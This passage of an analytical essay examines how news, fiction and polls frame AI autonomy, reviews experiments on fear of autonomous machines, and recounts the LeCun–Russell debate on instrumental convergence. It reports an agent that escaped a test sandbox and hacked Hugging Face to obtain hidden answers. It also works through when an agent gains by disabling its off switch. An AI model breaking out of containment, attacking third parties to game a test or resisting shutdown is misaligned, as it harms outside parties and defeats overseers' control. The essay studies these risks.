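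The coders counted operational autonomy, which is much more common in real systems than self-government. Articles about machines with their own aims were probably even rarer, since they would normally also describe the machines as acting without instructions. No published analysis appears to have counted these articles separately. The figures also cover only Singapore and date from before companies were selling AI agents that work unsupervised for hours.

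### How reporters described the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. This was a real event that resembled a film plot, and "rogue" was in headlines by the next day. The word appears in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* in Scientific American (Cameron, 2026), *OpenAI agent goes rogue and raids digital library* on the South African site IT-Online (Davison, 2026), and *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* in Engadget (Moon, 2026). The web address of a Reuters report from 21 July contains the words "went rogue during testing".

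Other headline writers used the word "escaped", as in ChinaTechNews's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and SC Media UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. In August, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging Face AI hack incident* that the agents had formed a "swarm". Stokel-Walker (2026), also writing for Scientific American, questioned in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* whether "rogue" was the right word.

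The table compares only headlines and the short summaries that accompany them, which are all that many readers see.

| Report | Words for what the agent did | Does it mention the assigned task? |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron, Scientific American, 22 July | "went rogue" | No |
| Davison, IT-Online, 22 July | "goes rogue and raids" | No, only that the agent "was in testing" |
| ChinaTechNews, 22 July | "escaped", "hacked" | No, only that there was a security test |
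| Stokel-Walker, Scientific American, 22 July | "pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended" | Yes, as "its objective" |
| Moon, Engadget, 25 July | "rogue", "hacking spree", "free for a week" | No |
| SC Media UK | "attacker" (in quotation marks), "escaped" | No, only that there was a testing sandbox |
| TechRadar, 27 August | "swarm", "escaped containment" | Partly: "whatever it took to achieve its goal" |

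In TechRadar's headline, "its goal" could mean the goal that OpenAI set or one that the agents chose for themselves, so readers can easily overlook the task the agents were given.

The two Scientific American articles came out on the same day but leave very different impressions. Cameron wrote that the agent "ran amok during a security test" and "freed itself from confinement", but did not say what it was trying to do. Readers have to supply a motive, and fiction has made the wish to be free the most familiar one. Stokel-Walker named the test, ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and explained that the agent broke into Hugging Face to get the hidden answers. That explanation makes the break-in look more like cheating on a test than an attempt to escape.

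As early as 22 July, ChinaTechNews reported that the agent had acted "in pursuit of its assigned objective", though only in the body of the story and without saying what the objective was. According to Cameron's headline, OpenAI admitted that its agent "went rogue", but in the statements she quotes, the company calls the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and doesn't use the word "rogue".

Experts disagreed about whether "rogue" was accurate. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought the agent had cheated rather than gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He added that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task, so the agent hadn't simply done as it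 was told. Neither said the agent had developed malicious goals of its own. Both accounts fit an agent that broke rules to complete its task, but a reader who sees only "rogue agent" can't tell whether the writer means that or a rebellion.

"Escape" has a similar double meaning. Security engineers use "sandbox escape" for any program that gets out of the restricted environment it runs in. Most readers of SC Media UK, a trade publication, would understand the word that way, but a general reader may think of a prisoner.

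Seven reports, mostly from technology sites, are too few to establish how common each wording was, but they show that a reporter could call the agent rogue without inventing anything about its motives, just by leaving out the task.

### What audiences come to believe

None of this shows that stories or headlines change what people think about machines. Researchers have studied the content of AI news far more than its effects. Sanguinetti reviewed 55 studies and found a notable lack of research connecting coverage with public perception, although several of the studies call for it.

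Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) made the connection for ChatGPT in the Netherlands in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, published after Sanguinetti had finished his search. They analysed 2,056 Dutch news articles from January to October 2023 and surveyed the same people repeatedly over that period. Their survey analysis covered 1,212 people at the start of the year and 750 by the autumn.

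Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much ChatGPT news each person had seen. For each outlet, they multiplied the number of days a week the person used it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks, then added up the results. Someone who read a paper five days a week scored 100 if it had run 20 such articles, and visiting a news site twice a week added another 20 if the site had run ten. The researchers compressed these totals with a logarithm so that a few very heavy readers would not dominate. To account for tone, they also multiplied by a score that ranged from −1 (every sentence about ChatGPT was negative) to 1 (every sentence was positive).

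People who saw more coverage were more likely to hear of ChatGPT. Among those who had not yet heard of it, the model predicted that 45 per cent with fairly low exposure would do so by the next survey, compared with 54 per cent with fairly high exposure. But exposure had no detectable effect on how much people expected ChatGPT to change society, or on whether they thought the change would be good or bad. Over the year, people came to expect slightly less influence and took a slightly more favourable view of it.

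This is good evidence that alarming news does not simply make the public alarmed, at least for one product in one country, but it is much weaker evidence about views of machine rebellion. Dubèl and colleagues did not ask whether people thought ChatGPT had aims of its own, and their measure of tone could not distinguish an article about a machine uprising from one about students cheating on essays. They also had to infer what people had read from the outlets they said they used. To avoid these problems, researchers could run an experiment in which they show some people a headline about a "rogue agent" and others a headline about an agent that broke into a company to cheat on a test, then ask both groups whose goal the agent was pursuing.

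The influence of fiction is even harder to measure, because almost everyone has grown up with these stories, which leaves no comparison group. Singler and Cave argue from the stories themselves, which show what ideas were available to audiences but not how many people took them seriously. Surveys don't help much either. Very few people mention "The Terminator" when asked to describe AI, but people can absorb the plot of "R.U.R." from films they no longer remember, and they can also enjoy those films without connecting them to real AI.

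## How belief in machine autonomy affects fear of AI

To test whether people fear a machine more when they think it acts on its own, psychologists can describe the machine differently to different people. Such experiments suggest that belief in autonomy makes machines seem more threatening, though the effect was small in the largest experiment. Only one experiment presented the machines as able to disobey.

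### Robots that can ignore commands

That experiment comes from *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017). American participants watched a video of robots performing tasks. Some learned that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and the others that the robots could only follow commands. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (2023) reports that the study recruited 176 participants through Mechanical Turk.

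Złotowski and colleagues measured how much people saw robots as a "realistic" threat to jobs, resources and safety, and as an "identity" threat to the sense that human beings are distinctive. People who had watched the supposedly autonomous robots saw more of both threats, had a more negative attitude towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Participants rated the threat from robots in general, so the description of a few robots in a video had affected their opinions of all robots.

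The researchers then used mediation analysis to test whether people opposed research because they felt threatened. If so, the link between the description of the robots and the opposition should shrink once the analysis accounts for how threatened each person felt. It did for both kinds of threat, and realistic threats often explained more of the link. Worries about jobs, resources and safety therefore seem to have mattered more than worries about human uniqueness. But the experiment varied only the description of the robots, not how threatened people felt. People who already disliked robots may have rated them as threatening for that reason, and mediation analysis is poor at distinguishing this from threat causing the opposition.

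A bigger problem is that the description changed several things at once. The autonomous robots needed less direction and could refuse commands, and viewers may have assumed they were more intelligent. Any of these differences could have caused the alarm. "Capable of disregarding commands" is also vague about motive, since it fits both a robot that refuses to lead a blind person into traffic and one that wants to be in charge. If the two groups were equal in size, each had 88 people, which is enough to reliably detect a moderate effect but not a small one.

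In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) tested autonomy without disobedience. They asked 163 German university students to imagine living with VIVA, a social robot the height of a primary-school child. In one version, the user comes home, says the robot's name and tells it to play some music. In the other, VIVA greets the user, hears that they want to relax, suggests a playlist and waits for them to agree. This more autonomous VIVA also moves around the flat on its own and decides when to recharge, but it never turns down a request.

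Stapels and Eyssel expected autonomy to make people more ambivalent. The more autonomous robot did leave students feeling more torn, but it did not increase a second measure of ambivalence, the mixture of positive and negative evaluations. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for each student's experience and comfort with technology. The risks students listed included loss of privacy and social isolation.

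The two experiments can't establish that people mind disobedience but don't much mind autonomy. They also differed in country, robot and method, and ambivalence is not the same as fear.

### What people mean by "autonomy"

The most thorough work on the question is *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026). They wanted to separate autonomy from sentience because stories about AI usually combine the two. They began with three pilot studies of 374 US adults to find out what people think the words mean.

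In the first pilot, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They described autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In the second, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. They put free will and self-control at the core of autonomy, along with not depending on others, choosing for oneself and being able to change one's goals. The third pilot, with 150 people, tested the descriptions of an AI that the researchers planned to use in their experiments.

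Ordinary Americans, then, understand "autonomy" much as philosophers do, not as most roboticists do. That makes it more likely that readers take a phrase like OpenAI's "highly autonomous systems" as a claim about free will. The pilot studies don't prove this, because someone may define autonomy as free will in the abstract and still call a vacuum cleaner autonomous without thinking it has free will.

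People also ranked free will among the capacities that go with sentience, along with emotions, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. So a researcher who tells people only that a machine has feelings may also lead them to think it makes its own choices.

### Four experiments with an assistant called Corion

Pauketat and colleagues then ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total. Everyone read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, searches for information and summarises it. Corion had the same skills in every version, so the experiments test the effect of autonomy better than ones in which the autonomous machine might also seem more capable.

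The first experiment varied only autonomy. In one version, Corion could not turn itself on and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. In the other, it could turn itself on whenever it liked and acted "completely independently from others in the world". When a breeze cooled the room, this Corion switched itself on and decided to give up its calculations and read about wind and heat. It resembled the car in Totschnig's discussion of Kant, which might abandon driving to pursue knowledge. Corion governed itself in this episode but did not defy an order.

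Participants then read about a bad day at work, in which Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues could stop. Afterwards they answered questions about Corion and about AI in general. Two sets of answers bear on fear, both on a scale from 1 to 7:

- **Perceived harm** was a person's average agreement with three statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people".
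- **Support for bans** was their average agreement with three statements about prohibiting advanced AI, one of which proposed a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans".

People who read about the autonomous Corion rated its autonomy at 75 out of 100 on average, compared with 12 for the other version, so the description had worked. They also rated AI in general as about half a point more harmful. Psychologists usually express such a difference as Cohen's *d*:

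$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{s}$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the average ratings in the two groups, and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' ratings vary. The effect on perceived harm was 0.28. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read about the autonomous Corion would give the higher harm rating about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

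The second experiment varied sentience instead. Corion either felt "intense pleasure" at the breeze or felt nothing. In the third, Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The fourth repeated the third with about twice as many people and dropped the words "autonomy" and "sentience" from the descriptions, in case they clashed with ideas people already had. The table gives the results as Cohen's *d*. The figures for Experiments 3 and 4 are converted from the test statistics in the paper, and "none" means no statistically significant effect.

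| Experiment | People | Autonomy: perceived harm | Autonomy: support for bans | Sentience: perceived harm | Sentience: support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | None | Not varied | Not varied |
| 2 | 256 | Not varied | Not varied | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | None | None | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | None | None | None |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful every time the researchers varied it, which is good evidence that the effect is real. But the effect got smaller as the samples grew. In the fourth experiment it only just reached statistical significance, and the equivalent of the first experiment's 58 per cent was about 53 per cent. Small samples often exaggerate effects, so the later figures are probably more accurate. The public may also have changed, as Pauketat and colleagues note that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT's release, when people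 had heard much more about AI.

The researchers also combined all the results in a meta-analysis, which averages effects across experiments. The average effect was 0.70 for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These figures are averages of seven outcomes, not measures of fear, and are much larger than those in the table. The outcomes include how autonomous, how sentient and how much like a mind people thought Corion was. Describing a machine as autonomous or feeling would almost certainly change those answers. When the researchers left out the ratings of autonomy and sentience, the average for sentience was still higher than the average for autonomy.

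Sentience had a larger effect than autonomy overall, mainly on whether people credited Corion with a mind, but fear was an exception. Sentience increased perceived harm only in the second experiment, where the story left open whether Corion was autonomous. People who read that Corion had feelings also rated it as much more autonomous ($d = 1.64$), and Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this inferred autonomy alarmed them. The later experiments fit this explanation. In those, the story specified whether Corion was autonomous, and its feelings no longer made AI seem more harmful.

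An experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) also suggests that believing robots could have minds does not in itself make people fear them. One group watched a video arguing that robots could have conscious minds, and another watched a video arguing that they could not. The first group saw no greater threat to human safety or jobs than the second. They saw a greater threat to human distinctiveness (an average rating of 5.06 against 4.08), but were more comfortable with robots. This is hard to reconcile with Singler's view that people expect anything with a mind to resent servitude. If viewers had assumed this, the first group should have seen robots as more dangerous.

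### More fear without more support for bans

People who thought AI harmful were generally more willing to ban it. The correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0.45 to 0.58 across the four experiments, with 1 being a perfect correlation. Yet describing Corion as autonomous raised perceived harm without detectably raising support for bans. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that learning about one AI's capacities may have little influence on what people want governments to do.

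The choice of questions may also matter. One statement proposed banning AI-enhanced humans and another concerned the development of sentient AI, but someone newly worried about software that picks its own goals has no particular reason to want either ban.

Another possibility is that autonomy affects support for bans, but too weakly for these experiments to detect. If fear carries over into policy views about as strongly as the correlation suggests, the first experiment's effect of 0.28 on perceived harm and correlation of 0.51 imply an effect of about 0.14 on support for bans. The observed effect was 0.12. Detecting an effect of 0.14 reliably would take roughly 1,600 people, and the experiment had 254. The fourth experiment was large enough to make an effect much above 0.1 unlikely, but its smaller effect on perceived harm implies an effect of only about 0.06 on support for bans. Autonomy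 evidently doesn't have a large effect on support for bans, but these results are compatible with a small one.

Złotowski and colleagues found more opposition to robotics research among people who had watched the video of autonomous robots. They asked about research on the kind of machine in the video, and they described those machines as able to ignore commands. Either difference from Corion's study might explain why their participants' policy views changed and those of Corion's readers did not.

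Opinions about policy can also change for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous people think AI is. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of US adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and midsummer 2026. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change within the margin of error.

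### Polls that join power to loss of control

Polls reach more people than experiments do, but their questions often combine capability with loss of control. From 23 to 27 October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely five predictions about AI were to come true at some point.

| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
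| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| AI will become so advanced that it helps solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

Of the Americans surveyed, 63 per cent expect AI to become too advanced to control, and 61 per cent expect it never to surpass human intelligence. These figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent of respondents must have thought both predictions likely.

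These people may have been consistent, because a machine can escape human control without being cleverer than people. A computer virus can spread across the world without being intelligent, and a company might lose track of thousands of AI agents that are each no more intelligent than a junior clerk. But Yahoo/YouGov offered the prediction that AI would become uncontrollable *because* it was so intellectually advanced, with no separate option for those who expected people to lose control for some other reason, such as carelessness.

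The prediction also leaves out what the AI would be doing. One respondent may have pictured machines turning on their makers, while another may have pictured software that runs the electricity grid and that nobody dares switch off because hospitals depend on it. The "Uprising" statement in the British survey by Cave and colleagues had a related fault, since it mentioned power but not revolt, which respondents had to infer.

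Some respondents seem to have answered loosely. Elsewhere in the same survey, 47 per cent said that AI would have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than the 53 per cent who thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least 6 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but didn't call its effect mostly negative.

Part of the explanation may be that people could answer "not sure" when asked about AI's overall effect, and 13 per cent did, while the published results for the five predictions have no "not sure" column. People without a firm opinion may have chosen "somewhat likely", the most popular answer to all five. The 25 per cent who thought it *very* likely that AI would become uncontrollable are a better guide to how many people firmly believe this, though even they may have meant different things by it.

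### Polls about ability alone

Capability can worry people even when a question says nothing about control. In December 2023, YouGov asked 2,082 British adults how they felt about AI at three levels of intelligence:

| AI's intelligence compared with the average human | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 47% | 38% |
| About the same | 37% | 50% |
| Higher | 26% | 60% |

The share who were comfortable fell by 21 points from the lowest level to the highest. Some people may have assumed that a more intelligent machine would be harder to control, but they had other reasons to worry. The same YouGov survey described AGI as AI able to do any intellectual task a human or animal can. In it, 57 per cent thought AGI would be bad for workers and 50 per cent thought it would be good for businesses, and a perfectly obedient machine could have both effects.

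People also object to relying on machines even when they accept that the machines are better at a job. Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that most Americans would want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI were proven more accurate. Nothing in the question suggested that the AI might have its own agenda. People might still want someone to explain the result, or someone to hold responsible if it was wrong.

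Polls by age suggest that a high opinion of AI's reasoning can go with pessimism about AI rather than reassurance. YouGov (2026) found that 48 per cent of US adults under 45 thought AI was at least as good as humans at reasoning and thinking, compared with 31 per cent of older adults. In the Annenberg survey, 47 per cent of people under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The pattern doesn't show that a high opinion of AI's abilities causes the pessimism, because the age bands don't match and younger people have more of their working lives to lose to automation.

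In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. When asked to explain why in their own words, they most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections, not that people would lose control of it. In the same survey, half of respondents expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 53 per cent expected it to worsen their ability to think creatively. Neither outcome requires a machine to disobey. A chatbot that wrote every essay its users requested might damage their skills more than one that sometimes refused.

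The order of people's reasons can change when a pollster supplies them. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. Asked to rate a list of reasons not to develop it, respondents gave the most support to those about human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power. They may well have been sincere, but agreeing that extinction would be a good reason to stop is different from naming it unprompted. People could also fear that AI would concentrate power even if it obeyed its owners completely.

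Other widespread worries could apply whether AI obeys or rebels. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5 per cent of Americans thought using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. Such outcomes could include a rebellion, but they could equally include a drug-discovery program following its instructions and producing a medicine with an unforeseen side effect. In the same survey, 64.4 per cent agreed that AI would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not. This worry is closer to the identity threat that Złotowski and colleagues measured than to fear for people's safety.

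### Extinction and nearer harms

Some critics say that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing. If they are right, people who fear extinction should care less about those harms. In a survey of Americans about technology in general, YouGov found that 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, 84 per cent about technology's effect on misinformation, and 83 per cent about its effect on personal privacy.

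So only 16 per cent were *not* concerned about misinformation. Even if all of them feared extinction, 25 per cent of the sample would still have feared both extinction and misinformation, or about six in ten of those worried about extinction. The real overlap is probably larger. Most people who fear that technology will end humanity evidently have more ordinary worries too. A single survey can't show whether those worries would be stronger if people heard less about extinction.

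Nearer harms also dominated the Annenberg survey in June and July 2026, partly because it had questions about them and none about losing control of AI. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61 per cent on children's safety online, 58 per cent on jobs and 51 per cent on the accuracy of online news. Interviewing ended on 19 July, shortly before reports that an OpenAI agent had "gone rogue" and broken into Hugging Face, so the answers can't show whether that news made people more afraid of machines acting on their own.

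## How the link with disobedience is used to dismiss AI risk

People may fear machines partly because they imagine them with wills of their own, so one way to reassure them is to say that machines have none. Some people argue that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, so even a brilliant machine would be safe. Others argue that a real AGI would be able to disobey, that today's systems can't, and that the dangers of AGI have therefore not arrived. Both arguments assume that a machine has to rebel before it can be a grave danger.

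### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made the case against fearing a takeover in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A machine would try to take over only if it wanted to dominate people, or to survive at their expense.
2. In animals, such wants come from natural selection and not from intelligence.
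3. AI systems have not been through natural selection, and people choose their goals.
4. So a machine could be far more intelligent than people without trying to take over.

Zador and LeCun write that intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate "than horns do". Female Asian elephants, for instance, are clever and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, but males of both species sometimes fight over mates. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with brains. Two species are a small sample, but their argument depends only on showing that an animal can be intelligent without that urge, and two are enough for that.

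They dismissed the idea of an accidental takeover by machines, but they never claimed that AI was harmless. They expected people to turn it into weapons, thought it might displace many workers, and could even imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a world war under human command.

Many people who worry about a takeover would accept most of this. The idea that intelligence provides means but not goals is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Häggström uses to defend warnings about AI. The dispute is over whether a machine must want to dominate people before it will act against them. Zador and LeCun attribute HAL's killings in "2001: A Space Odyssey" to self-preservation, but a machine can have a reason to protect itself simply because it has a job to finish.

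Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks predictions of an AGI catastrophe rest on three fallacies, according to a summary by the Internet Governance Project (2024). One is attributing human-like goals, desires and self-preservation to machines. This is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes machines must fear death as people do, but it doesn't answer someone who can explain why a machine with no feelings would still avoid being switched off.

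### Obedient, so not yet AGI

The other argument starts from a bundled definition of AGI:

1. A real AGI would have its own goals and could refuse orders.
2. Today's systems do only what people ask of them.
3. So today's systems are not AGI.
4. The gravest risks of AI come from AGI.
5. So the gravest risks are not here yet.

Few people state the full argument. Deutsch claims that an AGI would be disobedient, and LeCun came close to making the rest of the argument in a public exchange that followed his article with Zador. He wrote that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". He explained that engineers trained a system in advance to meet an objective, and that it then did its task without regard to that objective, so it could not depart from its original behaviour. He thought the debate was as pointless as arguing about the sex of angels until somebody had at least the beginnings of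 a design for an intelligent autonomous machine.

In 2019 this was a reasonable description of a program that labelled photographs, but it fits the agents of 2026 poorly. They can work towards a goal for hours and find ways to reach it that nobody planned, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

The argument would fail even without such agents, because the meaning of "AGI" changes partway through. At the start, it means a machine with a will. But people who warn about AGI usually mean a machine with certain abilities, as most published definitions do. Suppose a laboratory built a system that would design a deadly virus for anyone who asked. Because it always obeyed, the system would not be an AGI in Deutsch's sense, but it would be just as dangerous.

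LeCun appealed to obedience differently in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents in that year's incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes and called the incidents "totally preventable".

Perhaps the agents did exactly as they were asked, but they still broke into another company. LeCun's confidence must come from the belief that developers will build better sandboxes. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also complained that AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity, and had called this one of the main reasons AI may do great harm. LeCun and the researcher may agree about what went wrong and disagree only about how likely the laboratories are to fix it.

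### Fetching the coffee

The main reply to both arguments is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give a capable system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or acquiring money. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the 2019 exchange, in which a commenter, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. It would resist shutdown because it can't trade while off, and it would seek power because power helps it make money.

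Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, illustrated the idea with a toy problem. An agent earns a reward only by fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that would switch off the person. Russell pointed out that the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance of a shutdown. He gave the agent no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

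A small calculation shows why. Suppose that fetching the coffee is worth 10 points and that there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody switches the agent off first, in which case it scores nothing. The agent can leave its off switch alone or disable it:

$$V_{\text{leave}} = (1 - p)R = 0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

$$V_{\text{disable}} = R - c = 10 - c$$

Here $V$ is the agent's expected score, $p$ is the chance of a shutdown, $R$ is the number of points the task is worth, and $c$ is the number of points the agent loses by disabling the switch. Disabling the switch raises the agent's expected score whenever $c$ is less than $pR$, which is 2 points in this case. If the chance of a shutdown were only 1 per cent, disabling the switch would still raise the expected score as long as $c$ was less than a tenth of a point.

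Designers can change the answer by changing the scoring, though not every change works. The chance of a shutdown is 20 per cent in each row of the table.

| Situation | Score if it accepts the risk of shutdown | Score if it avoids shutdown | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling the switch costs nothing | 8 | 10 | Avoid shutdown |
| Designers deduct 5 points for touching the switch | 8 | 5 | Accept the risk |
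| They deduct 5 points, but the task is worth 100 | 80 | 95 | Avoid shutdown |
| They deduct 5 points, but for half a point of effort the agent can send the person on an errand | 8 | 9.5 | Avoid shutdown |
| There is no deduction, but the agent believes people use the switch only when finishing the task would do 10 points' worth of harm | 8 | 6 | Accept the risk |

A deduction works if it is large enough and covers every way of avoiding a shutdown. The last row is closer to Russell's recommendation to make the machine uncertain about what people want. An agent that takes a shutdown as a sign that it was about to do harm has a reason to leave the switch alone. If it disabled the switch, it would gain 10 points four times out of five and lose 10 otherwise, for an average of 6.

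The coffee agent is obedient in the sense that it pursues only the task it was given. Yet it would disable a person to get a cup of coffee, so a machine can have reason to act against people without wanting to dominate them. But this result is about an imaginary agent that knows about its switch, can disable it, and pursues only a single fixed score. It doesn't show how often systems trained by real companies will reason this way.

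### What LeCun and Zador replied

LeCun answered that the robot's interest in its own survival ends when it delivers the coffee, after which anyone can turn it off. That is true, but in Russell's example the robot has a reason to resist being turned off before the delivery, and some tasks, such as making as much money as possible, never end.

LeCun also argued that goals which are only a means to something else influence behaviour much less than hardwired ones. The calculation partly supports his argument. Avoiding a shutdown can never be worth more than the task itself, so a deduction of more than 10 points would always protect the switch from an agent with a 10-point task, provided it covered every way of getting around the switch. An open-ended task has no such maximum value for designers to use when setting the deduction.

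LeCun's main reply was that nobody would be foolish enough to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, which he compared to building a car without brakes. Russell responded that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and used Facebook, LeCun's employer, as his example. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said Facebook must have changed these objectives because they were wrong, and by then the platform was reaching billions of people. LeCun found this unremarkable, because the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them.

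Facebook could make the correction because its software had no way to stop engineers from rewriting it. A machine that could do the calculation above might have a reason to prevent such a change, since a new objective could keep it from completing its old task, much as a shutdown would. LeCun's plan to add safeguards as problems appear therefore works only if the machine continues to accept them.

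In another reply, LeCun argued that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, since a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. But a virus also kills without wanting to dominate anybody, so the comparison undermines the article he had just published. He also proposed machines designed solely to neutralise dangerous ones, which he expected to win because specialists beat generalists. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, took Russell to be worried that the defenders would be armed and could have faulty objectives too. LeCun said the defenders would be more like police, with authority over machines only.

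Zador questioned whether attacking people would be the coffee robot's best plan. He argued that people might retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could protect itself in many other ways, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He compared the plan to attack people to solving $x + y = 4$ with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the robot would kill, but it is less reassuring about control, because nobody could turn off the robot with the forcefield either. Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

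Bengio thought the argument came down to whether people can deal with misaligned objectives. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with, as an illustration, a 99.9 per cent chance of success, while Russell would not accept even that much risk to humanity's existence. LeCun listed points on which everyone might agree, including that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a fixed objective and that objectives must therefore be open to correction. He thought the two sides still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity, had a bad objective and could not be corrected. Whether a natural urge to dominate existed no longer mattered much to either side.

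### Guardrails as instincts

LeCun has since developed his answer into a proposal for how to build AI. In August 2025, Hinton suggested giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby (Fortune, 2025). LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea, "objective-driven AI". According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control*, he wants engineers to hardwire AI systems to act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder lists some of his simpler ones, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

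LeCun compares these guardrails to the instincts and drives of animals. In 2019 he and Zador argued that machines were safe because they lacked a survival instinct. He now argues that they will be safe because engineers will give them good instincts. This is a better answer to Russell, since a rule of submission would have the same effect as the deduction in the table. But it depends on whether engineers manage to build in the right drives, while the earlier claim that intelligence brings no drives is about how minds work, and people can assess it today.

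Choosing those drives is difficult. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's description of the part of his proposed machine that would contain them. To encourage empathy, the machine might feel "good" when it perceives joy in people nearby. A machine with that drive could learn to help people or to flatter them. LeCun's other examples include feeling good when it has a full energy supply and when it influences the state of the world. These are uncomfortably close to hunger and the desire for power. According to a Vanity Fair article that LeCun quoted in the 2019 debate, he had told the BBC that robots would not be built with such human drives. LeCun offers his examples only as possibilities, and a guardrail could take priority over the drives.

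The proposal also doesn't cover most of the AI now in use. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarises LeCun as saying on the Lex Fridman podcast that objective-driven systems can have an explicit rule such as "obey humans", but that large language models "are not controllable in this way". Companies build most of today's agents on large language models. By his own account, LeCun's best safeguard is for objective-driven systems, which are still in development.

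Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul on 12 October 2026, called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity. He added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He also expects progress to be gradual, which would give people time to correct mistakes, though this helps only if developers act on the early mistakes they see.

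### What 111 experts believe

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed and the average answer for each profession.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
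| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have a welfare that people should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
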